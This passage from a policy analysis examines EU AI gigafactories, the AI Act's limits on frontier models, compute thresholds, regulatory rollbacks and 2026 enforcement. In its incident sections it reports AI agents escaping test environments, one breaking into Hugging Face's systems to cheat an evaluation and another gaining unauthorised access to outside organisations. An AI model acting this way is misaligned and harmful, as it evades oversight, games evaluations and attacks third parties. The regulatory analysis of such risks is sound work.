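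Members of the Nordic-Baltic consortium such as Nokia and Skeleton could make money by supplying equipment even if the gigafactory earned little profit for its owners. The regulation requires stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest when a consortium includes technology suppliers. When the group announced its bid, Nokia's Mikko Hautala argued that Europe's AI ambitions "depend on infrastructure it can trust", according to Stan.

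Portugal, for example, is bidding for a site in Sines, a port town south of Lisbon with undersea cables, a deep-water harbour and a good power supply. Banco Português de Fomento, the state development bank, is steering the bid, and the government could spend up to €200 million on computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). EuroHPC would match that sum. Host governments must provide the same amount for the first phase of a large site, so Portugal appears to be aiming for one of those.

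European start-ups would benefit as users. Under the regulation, the EU's share of computing time is free for small and growing companies' private innovation work, for public bodies, and for research funded by certain EU programmes. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, supports the gigafactories for similar reasons. Few of its members are likely to train a frontier model, so they could want more gigafactories without objecting to a cap on the largest training runs.

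### American customers and American chips

The public purchase covers only part of a gigafactory's computing capacity, and finding customers for the rest may be difficult. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report cited by Associated Press, so a European site will struggle to compete on price. American cloud companies already rent a lot of computing capacity and could fill a large part of a site with a single contract.

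A gigafactory's core operations must take place in the EU, under the control of its European coordinator or host and the law of a member state. But EuroHPC lets an anchor customer such as Amazon or Microsoft run its part of the capacity itself, and the services it sells using that capacity may fall outside the general sovereignty conditions.

European AI companies had warned against this before the call. European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter to EuroHPC and the Commission, asked them to reject any consortium that a non-European cloud giant dominates and to reserve computing capacity for European users, with exceptions only where these clearly served Europe's strategic interests. Otherwise, the association argued, Europe would spend billions becoming more dependent on the companies it was trying to escape.

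The final call partly meets the first demand. It requires a European-controlled company to lead each consortium but does not reserve the whole site for Europeans. After the call opened, Open Future made a similar criticism, saying that the companies with enough demand to make gigafactories profitable are likely to be the ones that already dominate Europe's cloud market. It cited the Commission's analysis for a separate cloud law, which found that data-centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment faster.

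Open Future also questioned the size of the sites. It argued that by building them before the demand exists, the EU is steering European AI towards models that need this much computing power. This matters for frontier limits because a Europe that relied on smaller models would have less to lose from a cap on large ones.

The Commission replies that Europe will be able to develop advanced AI on its own infrastructure and under its own rules. EuroHPC JU treats the American customers as a way to make a site viable, particularly in its first phase. Bidders must explain how they will bring in more European customers over time. They should also have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software in use within four years of opening. They must screen everyone who uses the site, including the customers of an American cloud company.

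The screening is a safeguard against hostile users, but the plan for more European customers is weaker. EuroHPC's minimum requirements include a strategy with deadlines but no fixed share of capacity for European customers. The scoring also gives bidders a reason to seek large foreign customers. Financial feasibility makes up 40% of the first part of the evaluation, and letters of intent or contracts from future customers help demonstrate it. EU added value, which includes strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty, makes up 12%, although evaluators also consider sovereignty when they score the technical design.

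The same dispute applies to the chips. The Commission's letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm follow from the trade deal that the EU and the United States set out in August 2025, in which the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The whole gigafactory call is meant to raise less than that, about $34 billion at the exchange rate Associated Press used. The letters do not commit any consortium to an order. Bidders may choose other suppliers from Europe or friendly countries, and EuroHPC encourages them to add European chips during the expansion.

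The Commission puts access to the best processors first, because a gigafactory could not train competitive models without them. Its critics can answer that a site running on American chips, with an American company as its main customer, would leave Europe dependent on the United States for both equipment and income. Such a site would also give American companies, as suppliers of chips and buyers of computing time, a commercial interest in European rules on frontier training.

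## What counts as a binding limit on frontier AI, and how far the AI Act goes

The AI Act lets the Commission take a dangerous model off the European market, so it contains a binding limit on release, but it has no equivalent rule for training. A company that trained a frontier model in a European gigafactory and sold it only in the United States would probably never fall under the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

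### From disclosure to a halt

Suppose a company is training a model in a gigafactory. Halfway through, the company's own tests show that the model can break into power grid control systems without human help. The company wants to finish training the model and release it in four months. What happens next depends on which kinds of rule apply.

| Kind of rule | What it requires | What happens to the company |
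|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers must give regulators or the public information about their models | It reports the test result and carries on |
| Duty to assess and reduce risk | Developers must look for dangers and take steps against them | It trains the model to refuse such requests and makes the first judgment on whether that is enough |
| Outside evaluation | Developers must let independent experts test the model | The experts find a way round the refusals, but the company may still release the model |
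| Power to keep a model off the market | Developers must obey if a regulator forbids or reverses a release | It cannot sell the model, but it can finish the training and use the model itself |
| Condition for further training | Developers must meet a safety requirement before they train past a set point | It stops halfway until it can show, for example, that its safeguards work |
| Fixed cap or halt | Nobody may train above a set size, or at all for a set period | It stops, however good its safeguards are |

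A regulator's power to keep a model off the market, a condition for further training and a fixed cap are all binding limits, because each can stop something the developer wants to do. But the regulator's power has no effect until it is used, whereas a condition or a cap applies from the start.

The order is only a rough guide to how much a rule restricts in practice. A cap of 10^30 FLOP would not affect anyone today, while a duty to reduce risk could restrict a company severely if the regulator were demanding and the fines were high.

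### How quickly a gigafactory reaches the threshold

The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the law as amended in July 2026, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

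A gigafactory would reach 10^25 FLOP within days. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. For 100,000 H100s:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days

The same calculation for the site sizes in the gigafactory call, and for a customer that rents only 10,000 H100 equivalents, gives these times:

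| H100 equivalents in use | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (one customer's share of a site) | 29 days | 289 days |
| 25,000 (medium-sized site at opening) | 12 days | 116 days |
| 40,000 (large site at opening) | 7 days | 72 days |
| 75,000 (medium-sized site at full size) | 4 days | 39 days |
| 100,000 (large site at full size) | 3 days | 29 days |

So using a tenth of a large gigafactory for a month would be enough to bring a customer under the strictest duties.

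Developers may use this kind of calculation themselves. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates based on either the hardware or the model's architecture, as long as they are accurate to within 30%, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The total includes the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, but not the compute used in failed experiments.

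Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely take on these duties. Under the guidelines, they become responsible as providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which would take a large gigafactory at full size three days to reach and is far more than most adaptations need.

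Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. A company that books 100,000 H100s for a month knows in advance how much compute it will use, and the law firm Pinsent Masons points to a passage in the Act's preamble that makes the same assumption. If the two weeks started only at the crossing, such a company could have used almost 6 × 10^25 FLOP by the deadline.

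The threshold can change without a new law. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Raising the figure to 10^26 FLOP would exempt a customer that trained for less than a month on a full-size large site, unless the Commission designated its model individually. The Commission, which promotes the gigafactories, therefore has a fairly easy way to spare their customers the strictest duties, although it would need a technical justification.

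### Who has to comply

These duties fall on a model's provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A company that runs a site and only rents out its chips is not a provider, so these duties do not apply to it.

A gigafactory operator would become a provider if it sold a model of its own. This could happen, since some consortia include AI companies, such as Multiverse Computing in the Spanish bid. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually its coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the contracts.

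Some of the duties will affect gigafactory operators indirectly. *Article 55* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to protect both a model with systemic risk and its physical infrastructure. A developer that rents capacity in a gigafactory cannot do that without the operator's help. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the enforcement procedure, also lets officials demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model. The developer's contract with the gigafactory would need to cover both protection and access, because the European Commission would fine the developer if it failed to comply.

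### What the Act requires and what the Commission can do

All providers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. These are mostly disclosure rules. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds a duty to assess and reduce risk. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
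- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Commission can check this work. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for this. The implementing regulation allows access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging of what the evaluators do.

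These are strong inspection powers, but a developer does not have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. The AI Office decides whether to evaluate a model.

Article 93 contains the Act's binding limit on frontier models. The Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These requests are enforceable because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

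Christoph (2026) calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. A European start-up with sales of €50 million could in theory face a fine of 30% of its turnover, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate. The 3% maximum is lower than the 6% under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the 4% under the EU's data protection law.

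The Commission can also act before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation lets it order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is both a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the law. A developer might challenge such an order in court by arguing that the Act authorised the Commission to write procedures for its existing powers, not to add new ones.

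In the power-grid example, the Commission could demand the test results, send in experts and prevent a release in Europe, but it would probably start by talking to the company. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers available if these fail. A company can offer commitments during such talks, and the Commission can make them binding.

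### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not define how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, fills in some of the detail. The European Commission (2025) published it in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, among its lead drafters.

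The Code is voluntary. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information. Signing does not prove that a company complies with the Act, but the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

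For a new frontier model, a signatory works roughly as follows:

1. It writes a safety framework that describes the risks it will look for and how much of each it will accept.
2. It tests the model during development and compares the results with those criteria.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether to continue.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release, a requirement described in BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

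*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites two measures in the Code under which signatories may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they judge its systemic risks to be acceptable. This condition applies to further training as well as release, and nothing in the text of the Act is as explicit.

But CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although they must define this in advance, in measurable terms and based on what a model can do. Setting the criteria early makes it harder for a company to relax them just before a profitable release.

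The Code does not make different companies' criteria equally strict. In the power-grid example, one signatory might have decided to stop if a model could break into any grid unaided, and another only if the model succeeded against well-defended grids at least half the time. With the same test results, the first company might have to pause while the second continued, and both could be following the Code.

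One can reasonably argue that developers should set the criteria, because they know their models best and because methods for measuring dangerous capabilities change so quickly that a threshold written into law could soon be out of date. The AI Office can also object if a company's criteria are too lax, because signing the Code does not remove the duty to reduce risk under Article 55. If a signatory ignored its own criteria, the Office could use that as evidence that the company was failing in this duty. But to stop a training run this way, the Office would first have to show that the company's judgment was wrong, whereas under a condition set in law, the company would have to show that continuing was safe.

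### Models that stay off the European market

The Act regulates general-purpose models through the companies that place them on the EU market. It treats European and foreign developers alike, wherever they trained the model. This works well for a chatbot on sale in Germany, but less well for a model that the developer keeps to itself or sells only outside the EU.

#### Trained in the EU but never released

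Suppose the company in the power-grid example finishes training the model, decides not to release it, and stores it on servers in the EU. The Act would probably not apply, because it regulates only models that are on the EU market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. If so, the company would have no duty under the Act to protect the model from theft, even though a thief could use it to attack European power grids.

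A developer cannot avoid the rules by building an unreleased model into an AI system and selling the system. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the law then treats the model as being on the market too.

#### Research before release

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development activity before release. Read broadly, these exemptions could cover an entire training run.

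But Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development, and the Commission's guidelines say a model's life begins with its main training run. Pistillo helps reconcile these points by distinguishing whether the Act covers a model from what the developer of a covered model must do before release. A company preparing a model for sale in Europe should therefore assess the model's risks during training. If the company drops its plan to sell, the duties may lapse.

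This makes the law hard to enforce during a training run. Officials would have to rely on a company's plans for a product that does not exist yet, and the company could answer that its work was still research.

#### Used only inside the developer

Developers often use a model internally before they release it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Internal use can be risky, especially if a company uses its best model to design the next one. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

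The Act does not state clearly whether it covers such use, but Pistillo finds several arguments that it does. One is that the Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". This phrase refers to AI systems, but the duties for systemic risk concern models. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, replies that companies normally use a model internally as part of a larger system with its own tools and permissions, and that the model then counts as being on the market.

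The Commission takes a similar view. Its FAQ treats a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Act's preamble exempts other internal uses, but the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

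Two gaps remain. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A developer might claim this exemption for a model that only helps researchers build better AI, but could hardly do so if its legal department also used the model. The meaning of "in the Union" is also unclear when a company's staff in California use a model that runs on chips in a Portuguese gigafactory.

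California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, avoids some of this uncertainty by explicitly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. This requirement still does not limit what a developer may train.

#### Trained abroad and withheld from Europe

A model that an American company trains in the United States and does not offer in Europe is outside the Act's rules on general-purpose models. If another company later builds it into a product for the EU market, the original developer normally becomes responsible as the provider. But if the developer has explicitly ruled out use in the EU, the company that brought the model to Europe takes on the provider's duties instead.

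A company can therefore avoid the EU's rules by giving up European customers. A business as large as Google would lose a lot of money this way, but a company that wants to keep its best model for its own research would lose little. A ban on European sales also would not stop a model abroad from harming Europeans. For example, it would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, which began in a test environment.

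Some of these answers could change. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, but that they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. Christoph Winter, who edits a legal commentary on the Act, told the Institute for Law & AI that many of the Act's most important provisions on frontier AI can reasonably be read in more than one way.

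### Development or market access

The strongest argument that the Act limits development combines Articles 55 and 93. Article 55 covers risks that arise while a company is developing a model. Article 93 lets the Commission request "mitigation measures" when an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk. If a model might escape its developer's control during training, pausing the run would be an obvious way to reduce the risk. The Commission could request a pause and fine a company that refused.

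The text better supports a narrower reading. Article 93 lists three ways to stop a model (restricting its availability, withdrawing it and recalling it), and all concern the market. A company that had not released its model could also rely on the exemption for research and development. If legislators had wanted the Commission to be able to halt training, they would probably have said so, because that power would be much more intrusive than any they listed.

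The Act therefore limits access to the European market but not development itself, which it only regulates. It still gives companies a commercial reason to be careful during training, since few would spend hundreds of millions of euros on a model they might not be allowed to sell in Europe. But that reason is weaker for companies that depend less on European customers.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down how quickly it makes models more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, argued that much of what Amodei described had been binding in the EU since August 2025. That is fair for risk assessment and safeguards, but the Act does not limit how quickly a developer that meets all its duties may train larger models.

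Even strict enforcement of the AI Act would therefore be a fairly small commercial risk for a gigafactory's owners. If the Commission took a customer's model off the market, the site could lose the income from running it for European users, but it would already have been paid for the training. By contrast, a condition that developers had to meet before training further could leave chips idle in the middle of a contract, and a cap of 10^26 FLOP would end any single run on a full-size large site after about a month. Deciding whether to support such a condition or cap would be a harder test of the EU's willingness to limit frontier development.

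## Which AI rules the EU has loosened since 2025 and which it has kept

Since February 2025 the EU has abandoned a planned law on liability for AI and postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. It has kept the AI Act's duties on frontier models unchanged and began enforcing them in August 2026, as originally scheduled. By early December the Commission had announced only one use of its new powers over those models, asking companies for information.

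| Rule | What happened | Does it concern frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive | The Commission announced its withdrawal on 11 February 2025 and completed it in October | Partly, because victims could have used it to sue developers |
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | Only when someone uses a model for a high-risk purpose |
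| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | Only when a product contains one |
| Duty to train staff in AI | Weakened from 27 July 2026 | No |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Four more months, to 2 December 2026, for systems already on sale | Yes, for chatbots and image generators |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Kept, in force since 2 August 2025 | Yes |
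| Powers to enforce those duties | Kept, in force since 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| AI Office supervision of AI systems | Widened from 2 August 2026 | Yes, for products from a model's own developer |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | New, in force since 2 December 2026 | Only for products without proper safeguards |

### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. A victim usually has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, which is difficult when most of the evidence is inside the company's software. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive* (2025), the directive would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under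 certain conditions, presume that the fault caused the damage.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and deletes a Belgian clinic's records. The clinic can show that the developer broke a safety rule but not that the breach caused the escape. Under the directive, a court could have presumed the causal link if it was too hard to prove, and the developer would have had to rebut that presumption. This would have made carelessness more expensive for frontier developers, but it would not have been a binding limit, since no court could have used the directive to stop a training run.

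The proposed AI Liability Directive was still advancing in January 2025. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of it, had set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026, and a six-week consultation opened on 3 February 2025, as Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) reports. On the evening of 11 February, the same day InvestAI became public, the Commission published a list of proposals it planned to withdraw, which included the directive, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive* (2025).

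The shared date proves little, because the list was part of a work programme that the Commission publishes every year. LexisNexis' *EU to withdraw AI Liability Directive unless Parliament and Council commit* (2025) reported that the directive was added to the list at the last moment after pressure from Virkkunen, who is also the commissioner responsible for the gigafactories. LexisNexis connected this to a wider effort to simplify EU rules.

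The Commission said it withdrew the AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025). It had some grounds for this, since governments were sceptical and Parliament's internal market committee had called the law premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. But Poland, which was chairing the Council's meetings, wanted to keep working on the proposal, and LexisNexis reported that Parliament opposed the withdrawal. The Commission gave Parliament and the Council six months to commit to the law, then formally withdrew it in October.

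According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the directive's future already looked unpromising before the Paris summit. If that is right, the directive would probably have failed even without InvestAI.

Victims can use another new law, the revised Product Liability Directive. It covers software and lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving fault, if the product went on sale after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a business hacked by an AI agent would still depend on national law.

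### What the AI Omnibus postponed

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a package that also covered data protection and cybersecurity. Legislators separated the AI part and fast-tracked it so that it would take effect before the high-risk rules did, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council followed on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

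High-risk systems are those that can seriously affect people's safety or rights. Some stand alone, such as software for deciding who gets a job, a university place or a welfare payment. Others are part of a product that already needs safety checks, such as a medical device or a lift. Providers of both kinds will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the system. The Omnibus gave providers 16 more months to comply for stand-alone systems and 12 more for those in products.

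For some systems the delay could last much longer. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, a system already on the market when the rules start must comply only if its design changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Most software changes often, which limits the value of this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

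The Omnibus also made some permanent changes:

- Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI, where previously they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- AI in machinery no longer falls directly under most of the AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.
- The Commission can switch off individual high-risk requirements for products such as toys and medical devices if other EU laws protect people equally well.
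- Some of the concessions for small companies now extend to medium-sized ones.

### The Commission's reasons and the objections

The preamble to the Omnibus attributes the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply and the national authorities that would check them. It adds that starting on time would have raised companies' costs without giving them a clear way to meet the rules. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a broader reason. It quotes a minister from Cyprus, which had led the negotiations, calling the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

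Critics said the changes went beyond simplification, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called the wider package a major rollback of digital protections. Critics also object that the EU itself caused much of the delay. The Commission had still published only draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk when it announced the start of enforcement on 30 July 2026, and most governments had been late in naming a contact point for supervision. Job applicants and welfare claimants have to wait longer for protection because public bodies missed their deadlines.

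The official explanation, that standards are late, is convincing for the new dates, since a company can hardly follow a standard that does not exist. It is less convincing for the permanent changes. For example, late standards do not explain the weaker duty on companies to train their staff. Legislators justified that change by arguing that the old duty was a burden on smaller companies.

The legislators tightened the Commission's proposal in places. The Commission had wanted the start of the high-risk rules to depend partly on when the standards were ready, as Christoph describes, but the final law sets fixed dates. The Commission had also wanted to abolish the registration duty for companies that sell a system for one of the listed purposes but decide it is not high-risk. The final law keeps that duty but reduces the information they must provide.

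None of these changes makes it easier to train a frontier model. The Omnibus did not amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the duties in Article 55, the Commission's powers to evaluate and withdraw models, or the fines. The closest it came to loosening these rules was removing the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity throughout the EU. The Commission can now only publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate. The practical effect is small because companies can still use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply.

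The Commission would have had more reason to weaken these provisions than any others if it had wanted to protect the gigafactories' future customers. The delay may still help the gigafactories indirectly. A bank that can introduce an AI system for credit checks with less paperwork may buy more computing time, although it could buy it from any data centre.

### New powers over products, and a new ban

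The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying model. It also put the Office in charge of supervising AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems, including those for the police, border control and banks.

For this work, the Office gained the power to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company resists. If a company ignores an order, the Office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day.

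But these powers apply to AI systems, not to the models inside them. If OpenAI refused to hand over documents about ChatGPT as a product, the Office could impose daily penalties. To get documents about the dangerous capabilities of the model behind ChatGPT, the Commission would have to rely on the AI Act's older powers, which include one-off fines but no daily ones. The Office could probably use what it learned from inspecting the product to assess the model, because the European Parliament and Council allow it to use the information for any purpose under the AI Act.

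The new ban covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. A provider breaks the law if it designs a system for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

This ban can apply to a company as large as xAI, so the EU was still willing to prohibit some AI products in 2026. But its preamble says it should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images, so the ban is not a precedent for limiting development.

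### The Hugging Face incident

The first major test came in July 2026, days before the Commission's powers over frontier models took effect. OpenAI was evaluating two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, in what it believed was a secure environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face's working systems to cheat on the evaluation. Stan described it as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company.

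Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from "a company blog post", as 高 reported. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, said that Europe had responded with "silence", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

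Their criticism points to a weakness in the rules as well as in how the Office applied them. Developers of models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. But the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows up to five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company can publish a blog post before it reports to the Office and still meet the deadline. In July the Commission also could not yet fine a company for reporting late.

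The AI Act may not cover the incident. Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the law applies to models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed. OpenAI could argue that the models were part of its research, which the Act exempts before release. The Commission could answer that the duties on a model already on sale in Europe also cover later tests of it. That answer would be weaker for a model OpenAI had never released.

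### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The Commission now had its enforcement powers and some new sources of information. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced an online complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and a panel of 60 independent scientists to advise the AI Office. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, became the Office's lead scientific adviser.

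The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them 1 September. Mätzler's date is more reliable because his firm represents AI providers in the EU and dealt with the requests directly.

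Asked in September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could restrict or recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

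The Office next took a smaller step than a recall. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor their models, as Virkkunen revealed in October at an AI summit in Dublin. It also asked about the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission had tried dialogue first, as it had promised. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the Euronews report.

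In a further request in November, the Commission asked the two companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Members of the scientific panel had helped write the questions. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

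The answers to these questions could show whether the Hugging Face hack was exceptional or one of many similar incidents, and a company that gives false answers risks a fine. But by early December the Commission had announced no fines, no restrictions on a model and no formal evaluation under Article 92. When the scientific panel met on 23 November, it was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations.

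Three safety organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders in November, with support from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. According to Uuk's summary, they asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies say about their compute and test results, because the strictest duties still depend heavily on the companies' own statements.

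### Too few staff, or too little will?

The AI Office is small for what it has to do. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 employees in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, close to Stan's count of 36. If more than 30 companies received the August requests, the safety team has roughly one person per company, and its staff also have to follow new research, prepare evaluations and respond to incidents.

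The Omnibus added to this work by making the Office responsible for products as well as models. It promised the Office "adequate resources" but did not guarantee a number of posts. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees in the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them joined the two teams, the teams would grow from 72 people to 110. According to Christoph, Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

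If each of the 38 new posts cost €150,000 a year, the total would be less than €6 million a year. The EU has budgeted €1 billion for the first phase of the gigafactories, so a lack of money would be a poor reason not to fund the posts.

More staff would not help if the Commission were unwilling to act against a powerful company. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She suggested that the Office concentrate its few employees on the developers of the most capable models. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic fit that advice, but they came only after incidents had become public.

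It is too early to conclude that the Commission lacks the will to enforce the AI Act. By the end of July 2026 it had announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, despite threats from US President Donald Trump. That was more than two years after it opened its investigations of Google under that law in March 2024. By that standard, four months without a fine under the AI Act is normal. An evaluation is a better early test than a fine, because the Commission can begin one without first proving that a company broke the law.

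## What the EU supports in international talks on frontier AI

The AI Act can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but the EU would need an agreement with other countries to limit training in California or Hangzhou. By early December 2026, its leaders had called for global AI rules and encouraged the leading companies to slow down. None of their main statements supported a binding international cap on frontier training or a halt to it.

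A politician who calls for "global rules" may want any of three quite different things:

- Cooperation: governments share test results, warn each other about incidents or agree on common standards. Some treaties belong here too, because they bind governments but leave companies free to decide how fast to develop AI.
- Voluntary pacing: companies slow down by choice, perhaps with help from governments.
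- A binding treaty limit: governments promise each other to stop or cap certain training runs or releases, and enforce this on their own companies.

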